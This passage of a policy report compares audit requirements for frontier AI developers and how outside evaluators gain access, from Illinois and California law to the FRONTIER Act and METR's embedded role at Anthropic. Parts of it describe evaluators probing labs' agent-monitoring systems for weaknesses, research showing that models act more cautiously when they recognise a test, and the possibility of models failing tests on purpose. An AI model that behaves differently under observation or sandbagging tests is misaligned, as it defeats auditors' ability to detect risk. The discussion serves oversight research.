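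The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviations, explain why they occurred and recommend improvements to the developer's compliance processes. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. To help readers judge the audit, the report must disclose who worked on it, any conflicts of interest they had, the methods they used and the kind of information they saw. The lead auditor signs the report.

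Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It may redact the report as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify what it removed. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

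State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact the version they see too. The Act gives them no routine right to an unredacted report. Legislators evidently expected officials to obtain one sometimes, perhaps during an investigation, because the Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests.

A federal audit could eventually replace the Illinois one. The Act lets a developer comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated as equivalent. Among other conditions, the federal document must require independent audits at least as strict as those in Illinois.

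### SB 1047 used similar words for a broader audit

Two years earlier, SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required every developer of a covered model, regardless of revenue, to hire an auditor each year from January 2026. The auditor would have checked "compliance with the requirements of this section", almost exactly the phrase that Illinois later used.

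The difference is that "this section" in SB 1047 included the duty of reasonable care and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, both described earlier. The developer's safety protocol also had to specify protections that would satisfy the duty of care if the company implemented them successfully. An auditor checking compliance would therefore have had to consider whether the protocol was good enough, and Northlake's protocol would probably have failed.

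The California State Assembly analysis supports this reading, since it describes the bill's risk assessments and safeguards as subject to third-party auditing. But the bill never used the word "adequacy" for the auditor's task, and an auditor might have read the job more narrowly. Reasonable care is also a standard that courts usually apply after something has gone wrong. The bill gave some guidance for court cases, such as comparing a protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. A state agency would also have issued regulations for auditors, but the bill was vetoed before any of this could be tested.

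SB 1047 would also have made the other kinds of checking easier. A developer would have had to write its protocol objectively enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, and record its safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them.

The bill would also have required the company's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement each year for the Attorney General, assessing the risk that complying with the protocol might still not be enough to prevent critical harm. Northlake's executives would therefore have had to assess their own 90 per cent line in writing.

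Illinois's provisions on internal controls, the lead auditor's signature, publication of a redacted report and the five-year retention period closely follow SB 1047, but Illinois left out that bill's reasonable-care standard, its regulations for auditors and the Attorney General's right to see the unredacted report on request.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

The FRONTIER Act would separate compliance from adequacy and assign each to a different kind of outsider. Its sponsors took it from the Great American AI Act, a broader draft, as Baeza Garcia reports in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). The July text, published on Trahan's website, sorts frontier developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, counting affiliates:

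| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual compliance audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual compliance audit and continuing adequacy review |

A company must meet both figures to enter a tier. Revenue is a three-year total, so a company with steady sales of $1.7 billion a year would pass the $5 billion mark. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation.

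The federal bill's tiers would cover some companies that the Illinois law does not. A laboratory that earned $60 million over three years and spent $2 billion on AI would need an annual audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. Neither would require an audit of a laboratory that had spent $12 billion but had no revenue yet. SB 1047 would have, because it had no revenue test.

For large developers, the annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, and the required contents of the audit report are almost word for word the same. But the auditor checks only compliance with the developer's own framework, whereas the Illinois auditor also checks the transparency reports and the other duties in the section. The bill partly makes up for this by having a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment. If those requirements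 were demanding, Northlake could not have written such a weak framework.

The government would also see more than in Illinois. A developer that redacts a published report must send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. Confusingly, under another clause, officials who request an audit report get access only to a redacted version.

Very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. The IVO would review the developer's framework, its governance, how it monitors risks and how it responds to those it detects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes this as an ongoing assessment. The assessment would cover the developer's internal use of its models as well as their release.

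The IVO must report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommended corrections, and the IVO has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion, and publish a summary with a redacted copy of the report.

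The July text does not directly require the developer to carry out the corrections. Northlake could answer every recommendation on time, receive an opinion that its plans were inadequate, and still have met its deadlines. The Under Secretary would have to specify in licensing regulations when corrective action is mandatory, so the procedure's strength depends on rules that don't yet exist. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

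### How safe is safe enough?

The IVO's yardstick is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as mitigation that is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. In the simplest reading, a model passes if

B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit in a year, p is the probability of a catastrophe in that year and L is the loss if it happens.

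Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10 million people. Its expected toll is 100 deaths a year. If the model also speeds up medical research enough to save an expected 500 lives a year, the benefits outweigh the risk and the model passes. It would still pass at any attack probability below 1 in 20,000 a year.

Suppose that a cheap safeguard would cut expected deaths from 100 to 10 a year. Read literally, the federal definition doesn't require the developer to add it, because the model already passes. Under a duty of reasonable care, as in SB 1047, leaving out such a cheap precaution would normally count against the company. The federal definition would also allow more risk from more useful models.

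The Under Secretary could tighten the test by setting minimum requirements for assessments. But regulations could not supply the most important number, the yearly probability of an unprecedented attack, because nobody can measure it precisely. Two IVOs whose estimates differ tenfold could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Estimates of the benefits are little more reliable, and developers have a strong incentive to make them large.

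### When the model changes between audits

A model can change in an afternoon, but a yearly audit may not review the change until months later. The fine-tuning experiments described earlier showed that a single training example can undo much of a model's training to refuse. If Northlake let customers fine-tune its model in March, an auditor starting in November would mainly check whether the company had published the right documents in the spring. Even that check would depend on whether the change counted as substantial under Northlake's own framework.

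The FRONTIER Act deals with change more directly by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The Act's examples are enabling a new way to fine-tune the model, releasing its weights and adding a feature. The Under Secretary would write the detailed criteria and could order an extra assessment after such a change. The definition doesn't clearly cover a developer that retrains a model and makes it more capable but offers it to customers exactly as before.

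If new information, new capabilities or changes to a model convinced an IVO that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to file a supplemental report within seven days.

These checks all apply to the company that trained the model. A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model needs no audit under Illinois law or the federal bill. An adequacy review could still protect the public from derivatives, because the reviewer can check whether the original developer tested what outsiders might do with the model. A compliance auditor checks this only if the developer promised such tests.

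### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In September he hoped the House Energy and Commerce Committee would hold a hearing in November, and suggested the bill might join a larger package for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

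The bill was still in committee at the start of December, and Trahan had not finished rewriting it. Democrats will take over the committee in January, and Frank Pallone of New Jersey is positioned to chair it, according to Keith (2026), in *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*. The two tiers are therefore still a proposal and may return in a different form. The July text would override state audit rules, including those in Illinois, if Congress passed it.

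### Outside checks in Europe, California and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice relies mainly on model testing. A provider that signs the code agrees to test any model with systemic risk and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it too. The provider can skip the external evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, by the comparison described earlier, or if the provider searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

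The code also requires the provider to assess, at least once a year while the model is on the market, whether its framework is still appropriate and whether the provider has followed it. The provider makes this assessment itself, but the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the framework and can challenge it. Northlake would probably have learned about its model's laboratory skills from the external evaluators, as long as they tested the model with tools and with its refusals removed.

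SB 53 does not require audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, and its transparency reports must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. The disclosure still has some value because customers and journalists can compare companies, but a mention of "external experts" may refer to anything from a phone call to two months of testing.

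In September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two bills that set standards for third-party audits and independent assessments of AI systems, according to MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026). These may be SB 813 and AB 1405, the two bills on outside checkers, whose outcome was uncertain.

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same month, on 29 September, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor can report to a board committee instead of the managers under review. But an audit of internal controls is closer to a compliance audit than to a judgement on whether the controls are strong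 enough, and no court can enforce the accord if a company ignores its auditor. The accord is also unlikely to count as a federal equivalent in Illinois, where the designated document must require audits.

| Instrument | Status | What outsiders check |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | Compliance, including the duty of reasonable care |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law, audits from 2028 | Compliance with the duties on frameworks, transparency reports and statements |
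| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Compliance with the framework and, for very large developers, its adequacy |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code linked to a binding law | The model itself, with exceptions |
| SB 53 | Law | Nothing by duty; developers disclose any outside assessments |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal controls |

### Who should judge adequacy?

Compliance audits are less controversial than judgments of adequacy, because whoever judges adequacy can tell a company that its safety plan isn't good enough. Saxena reported that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told an industry conference that third-party auditing already had support from both large AI developers and safety advocates.

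The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would give this job to licensed private verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the idea, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It proposes that the government set one public standard, license competing verifiers to test companies against it, and revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proves unreliable. Verifiers could then improve their methods without waiting for a legislature, and could hire specialists whom a government department might struggle to recruit.

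The developer chooses and pays its verifier, which is the scheme's weak point. Northlake would have reason to prefer the IVO most relaxed about multiple-choice tests, and an IVO that wanted Northlake's business would know this. The threat of losing its licence would discourage an IVO from being lax, but catastrophes are so rare that a lax one could operate for years before anyone noticed. The bill also protects a licensed IVO from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models it assessed, unless someone proves wilful misconduct, so the licensing office would have to provide nearly all of the accountability for real-world outcomes that Fathom describes.

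Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, favours a government agency instead. The best argument for this is that whether a safety framework is adequate is partly a political question. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help with an attack, but they have no special authority to decide how many expected deaths the public should accept in return for faster research. An agency answers to elected officials, can see classified information about threats and doesn't need the developer's business. But it may lack staff who understand the newest models, and an administration that wanted faster AI development could press it to approve weak frameworks.

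A more sceptical position is that nobody should issue official verdicts yet, because the standards are too immature. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which accountants have developed over decades, but no comparable standards exist for judging whether a framework would prevent a catastrophe. Developers, testers and officials have not agreed on which score should count as dangerous, how hard a tester must try to bring out a hidden ability, or how long a result stays valid. Officially declaring a framework adequate could therefore reassure people more than the evidence justifies.

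The FRONTIER Act seems to reflect some of this concern. The duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with capacity to take on the work, so it would never begin if no applicant qualified. The bill would also require Congress's audit office to report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

But if no outsider judges adequacy, the developer decides what is adequate. Northlake would keep using its 90 per cent line and get a clean audit every year. Illinois will be in roughly this position in 2028, unless the legislature adds a safety standard or federal law replaces the audits.

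The review should be included even while standards are too immature for a simple pass or fail, because some defects are obvious without an agreed standard. A reviewer doesn't need to know the correct threshold to see that Northlake never tested a fine-tuned version of a model that it lets customers fine-tune. Private reviewers could report such defects now, with their evidence, and leave a public official to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

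The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close to this arrangement, but an official's clearest power to restrict a model applies only once the danger is imminent. Fathom, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked for government tools to make companies close known gaps earlier. Without those tools, an IVO could find every flaw in Northlake's framework, but no one could make the company fix them until the Under Secretary issued regulations or an emergency arose.

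## Who may audit, and how much can auditors see?

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but keeps no register of the people who may carry them out. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which regulate AI auditors but do not require any developer to hire one. According to a guide on Mondaq (2026), California is the first state to regulate who may conduct AI audits.

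### Compulsory registration under AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines this as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. This describes a compliance audit, so someone who only tests a model, for example by trying to get weapons advice out of it, probably doesn't have to register. An auditor hired for the Illinois audit may not have to either, since "state law" in a Californian statute most naturally means California's.

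To register, an auditor pays a fee and tells the agency which laws it audits under, which standards it applies and what supports any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes this information beside a notice that registration isn't an endorsement. The Act requires each audit team to have the necessary skills between them, but the agency doesn't have to check this before registering an auditor.

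The rules on independence are more demanding:

- An auditor may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a relationship.
- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a control that it designed for the company.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
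- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

The 12-month cooling-off period applies only to people who move from the company to the auditor. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Auditors can now join the company right after signing a report, and the hope of a job there could make them as lenient as past employment could.

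The auditor must give the company a report that describes any deficiencies and how to fix them. The report must also disclose material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access, such as not being able to interview the safety staff. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish the report. The auditor must keep it for at least ten years, along with the documents that support its results. In Illinois, the developer keeps the report, so an investigator there depends more on the company's own files.

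Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own standards instead of the Act's rules on independence and reports. The state's accountancy board, which already regulates them, would investigate complaints. This option makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter the market, although accountants' skill in checking company records doesn't qualify them to judge a biology test.

### Voluntary status under SB 813

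SB 813 creates a higher, optional status, the independent verification organisation (IVO). An auditor can apply for it by showing expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing the right measurements. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) lets an IVO charge the companies it assesses market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must set procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, for instance over a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

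Unlike the FRONTIER Act, which would make the largest developers retain an IVO, SB 813 doesn't require any company to engage one.

The main incentive to do so is a possible advantage in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from the development, modification or use of an AI model, an audit performed to a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The bill's 2025 version was more generous. LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*, describes a legal presumption that might have protected developers of certified models. According to Mondaq's guide, the final wording suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though its exact meaning is unclear.

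The clause could also hurt a developer, because it refers to any audit that has been performed, including one in which the company did badly. Suppose an IVO warned Northlake, the hypothetical company with the 90 per cent line, that the company had never tested a fine-tuned version of its model. If Northlake ignored the warning and someone later used a fine-tuned version in an attack, the victims' lawyers would want to use the audit as evidence. A company that expects protection from an audit therefore has a reason to fix what the auditor finds, or to commission a narrow audit that finds little. The clause also covers modification, so a business that fine-tunes another company's model could have its own changes audited and rely on the result.

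### The executive order and the November recommendations

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed up their implementation. The order moved the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs from January 2028, as set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. The agency must also complete key work on the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The ban on unregistered audits still begins in 2029.

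The order also asked experts whether the state should go further. As Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026) reports, one option was to require frontier developers to have an IVO in their laboratories for regular audits. Another was to require outside verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that companies already file.

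Newsom published a four-person panel's recommendations on 18 November. The panel proposed that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. Legislators, who return on 7 December, would have to turn these recommendations into law.

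People who want better audits disagree about how much legal requirements help. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, worries that companies may test their models mainly to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replies that organisations tend to do the minimum when they do assessments only to satisfy a law. Both problems are real, but compulsory audits have one clear advantage, because a company can cancel a voluntary audit when it expects bad news.

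### What each kind of access can show

An auditor's conclusions depend on what the developer lets it examine. Each form of access below lets an auditor answer different questions, so it may need several at once.

| Access | Question it can answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Does the product on sale refuse harmful requests? | What the model can do once someone gets past its safeguards |
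| Version without safeguards | How much could the model help an attacker? | Whether the safeguards would stop the attacker |
| Raw reasoning | Does the model write down plans to deceive or signs that it has noticed a test? | Reasoning that it does not write down |
| Weights | How easily could someone remove the refusals or bring out a hidden ability? | What the company knew and decided |
| Training and test records | Did the company run the tests it promised and report the results accurately? | Anything that nobody recorded |
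| Staff interviews | Who made the decision to release, and did anyone object? | Whatever staff forget or withhold |

A tester who uses the public interface can only test a model and its safeguards together. If the product refuses to help with a virus, the tester can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. Developers can therefore supply a version with the filters off and little or no training to refuse. The tester can use this version to learn what the model knows, but still needs the ordinary version to find out whether the safeguards work.

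A tester who has the weights can also fine-tune the model and study the calculations inside it, which would have exposed Northlake's problem directly. But an auditor needs to see records and talk to people to find out whether managers at Northlake saw a warning and ignored it, because no test of a model can show that.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors most need access to a company's staff. He told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents is as helpless as one with none. An engineer can point to the three documents that matter, or explain why a test was set up in an odd way.

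Deeper access also creates a security risk, because every outsider who can reach a model is another target for thieves. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Developers therefore have a fair reason to keep weights on their own machines and let auditors work there, but they then control the auditors' equipment.

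### How much confidence an audit deserves

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels measure the strength of the evidence, so they could apply to both compliance audits and adequacy reviews.

At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of the whole organisation. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

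AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Suppose Northlake reports a score of 84 per cent on its virology test. An AAL-1 auditor might accept that Northlake ran the test as described, while an AAL-2 auditor might compare the score with internal logs and question the staff who ran it. An AAL-4 auditor would have to rule out that Northlake had forged the logs, tested a weaker model or trained the model to fail on purpose.

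Even the best audits available today depend on some honesty from the company being audited. They can catch weak arguments, mistakes and broken promises when a company cooperates, but they offer much less protection against one that sets out to cheat.

Several of the paper's more than 40 authors work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Fathom. These organisations would benefit from a larger market for audits. The paper's scale is still useful to a sceptic because it requires auditors to admit how little some audits prove.

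### The contracts behind outside evaluations

No federal law, and no state law yet in effect, gives outside evaluators a right to enter a frontier laboratory. Evaluators get access by contract, and the developer can usually decide whom to invite and on what terms.

Those terms used to be very restrictive. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* warns against calling this work an audit or meaningful oversight. The terms still include confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels, from public material to information that only a few of its staff may see.

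The right to publish has caused more conflict. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a source told Reuters that the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks. METR responded with proposals that included private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

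METR tested one workable compromise in a pilot earlier in the year. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, to assess the risks from AI agents inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could then decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control over the public report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026).

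METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers can't verify this, but it is more informative than redactions alone.

Auditors may also get only a few weeks with a model that its developer has worked on for many months. The assessment period for that pilot, which covered four companies, ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR's tests of internal monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI took three weeks each.

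Who pays for an audit varies. California's laws assume that the audited company pays. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though its *Featured Research* page acknowledges that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens to use them for free. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

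On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. He saw this partly as a way to verify that an agreed slowdown was happening. OpenAI promised a similar arrangement.

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to the METR employees as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits.

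METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories it defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the hidden text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Only METR has this level of access. Anthropic's scheme has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic lists four conditions for evaluating frontier models: expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish without prior restriction. Its lowest tier does not meet the last of these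 conditions.

OpenAI has moved more slowly, at least in public. In mid-October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* still described OpenAI's plan as a promise. A week later METR published the results of three weeks of work inside OpenAI, but that was a single fixed-term project. METR's list of its work up to 5 November mentions no standing team there.

Chiodo doubts that embedded auditors can stay impartial, because they get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays, and soon find it hard to criticise people who have become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

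Anthropic compares its scheme to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports working on site, but a bank can't choose its examiners or send them away, and Anthropic chose METR. Some closeness is also unavoidable if auditors follow Chiodo's advice, because they need to talk to people and will get to know them. Rotating the auditors would help, as would barring them from taking a job with the company soon afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods in both directions, which is the half of the rule that California dropped.

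Both critics also object to the redactions. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. The ban on seeing model architecture is a harder case, because anyone assessing whether staff could monitor a model would very much need to know if it did more of its reasoning in a form people can't read. METR can report that it lacked this information, but the public still won't know whether the model reasons this way.

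### What outside reviewers have found

The most useful published example is METR's review of the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger that AI will take over AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR mainly criticized a survey in which Anthropic asked its staff how they used its models. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the number of people asked and the wording and coarseness of the questions. Its earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially at an earlier stage than the one Anthropic considered.

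This is an adequacy finding. METR showed that Anthropic's evidence could not establish that the risk was low, though it did not show that the risk was high. A compliance auditor could have confirmed that Anthropic published a report, did the survey and described the results correctly, and would have had nothing to criticise.

METR saw only part of that evidence. The section relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey, which the report only summarised. Anthropic had shared some of this material with METR through other collaborations. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) says that METR did not check whether Anthropic was right to leave the information out of the report.

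For an earlier review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, METR (2025) drew on more kinds of evidence: unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. All of this evidence came from Anthropic, so a false answer could have gone unnoticed unless it contradicted other evidence.

Outsiders have also attacked the developers' safeguards directly. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to get past Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also found several new weaknesses.

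These results are strong evidence because a vulnerability that a tester has demonstrated is real, whoever paid for the test. But a small team can prove that a safeguard has holes much more easily than it can prove that none remain. METR's staff member examined only some of Anthropic's systems and might have found more problems in another three weeks.

### Models that recognise a test

Outside testers also assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In August 2026, Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, reported an experiment that varied who the user appeared to be while keeping the task the same. When the user seemed to work at an AI company, frontier models tended to give more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical.

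The effects were small on average, but older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user. Newer models no longer do so visibly. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this.

A larger effect could make an audit much less likely to catch misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of ordinary sessions and an auditor runs 300 tests. If the model behaves the same way in tests, the chance that the auditor sees no failures is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If the model recognises nine in ten tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those, its failure rate across all the tests falls to 0.1 per cent. The chance that the auditor sees no failures then rises to 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74 per cent, although the model misbehaves just as often in ordinary sessions.

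Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past conversations don't help to anticipate new problems. They are both right, which is a reason to use both tests and records of real use. Tests can explore dangers that haven't happened yet, and the records can show whether the tests were realistic.

Embedded evaluators may be better able to make this comparison, because they could examine how a model behaves when the company's own engineers use it for ordinary work. But METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so it may see little of how the model behaves for customers, including those who have fine-tuned it.

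### Who pays the auditor, and who chooses it

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, compares auditors paid by developers to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for a favourable rating. She proposes that companies and governments pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

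Pooled money would remove one source of pressure on auditors, but METR's experience suggests that another would remain. METR takes no fee from the companies it evaluates, yet METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with laboratories so that they will want to keep working with them. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators who worry about whether they will be given access again.

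An evaluator therefore depends on the developer for both access and money. The November panel suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies, which would address both dependencies because an auditor would not need the developer's goodwill to get its next assignment. In a public letter in September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators instead urged companies to admit several evaluation groups and give each one full editorial control and the same access as the company's own safety staff. A lenient group would then risk being contradicted by the others.

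### Too few auditors, and findings that expire

All of these plans need many more qualified people. Chiodo argues that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, since nobody can audit work they don't understand. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, thinks six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts that they will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and will leave something important unreviewed.

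Krell's security firm may gain from a larger market for reviews, but his arithmetic is hard to dispute. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract to specialists, so that a biosecurity group and a cybersecurity group could contribute to one audit. They also propose an accreditation programme and a body to audit the auditors. These measures would make better use of the few experts available, but would not quickly add more.

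Companies, regulators and auditors are recruiting from the same small group of people, which adds to the shortage. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment paper on California's law, lists some of its contributors' new jobs. One has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third California's Office of Emergency Services, which is to be consulted on the new rules under Newsom's order. Strict rules against moving between companies, regulators and auditors would make the shortage worse in the short run.

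Auditors also have to revisit their findings as models change. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their conclusions hold, and that the conclusions lapse automatically when those conditions change. A major release or a serious incident would prompt a new review, and automated checks would look for smaller changes. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe the limits of what they examined but sets no expiry date for their reports, so a company could still show customers a favourable report on a model it has since retrained.

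## Which rules stop a model's weights from being copied?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, block dangerous requests, close accounts and switch the model off. The developer can't do any of this with a copy of the weights that someone else holds. The copy keeps working after the developer fixes or withdraws the original, and nobody can recall it.

A model's weights are expensive to produce but fit in a relatively small file. A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about four and a half hours. Training it costs about $140 million in computing alone, at the prices used earlier.

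No single law covers copying a model's weights. Security rules cover theft by intruders or employees. If the developer licenses or publishes the weights, the licence sets the terms. Export controls can apply when weights go abroad, and a few proposals deal with models that copy themselves. Training on a model's outputs doesn't copy its weights, so it raises different legal questions.

### Security duties against theft

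General laws against computer intrusion and trade secret theft punish people who steal a model's weights. AI laws add duties for the developer, but the American ones mostly require only a plan for protecting the weights.

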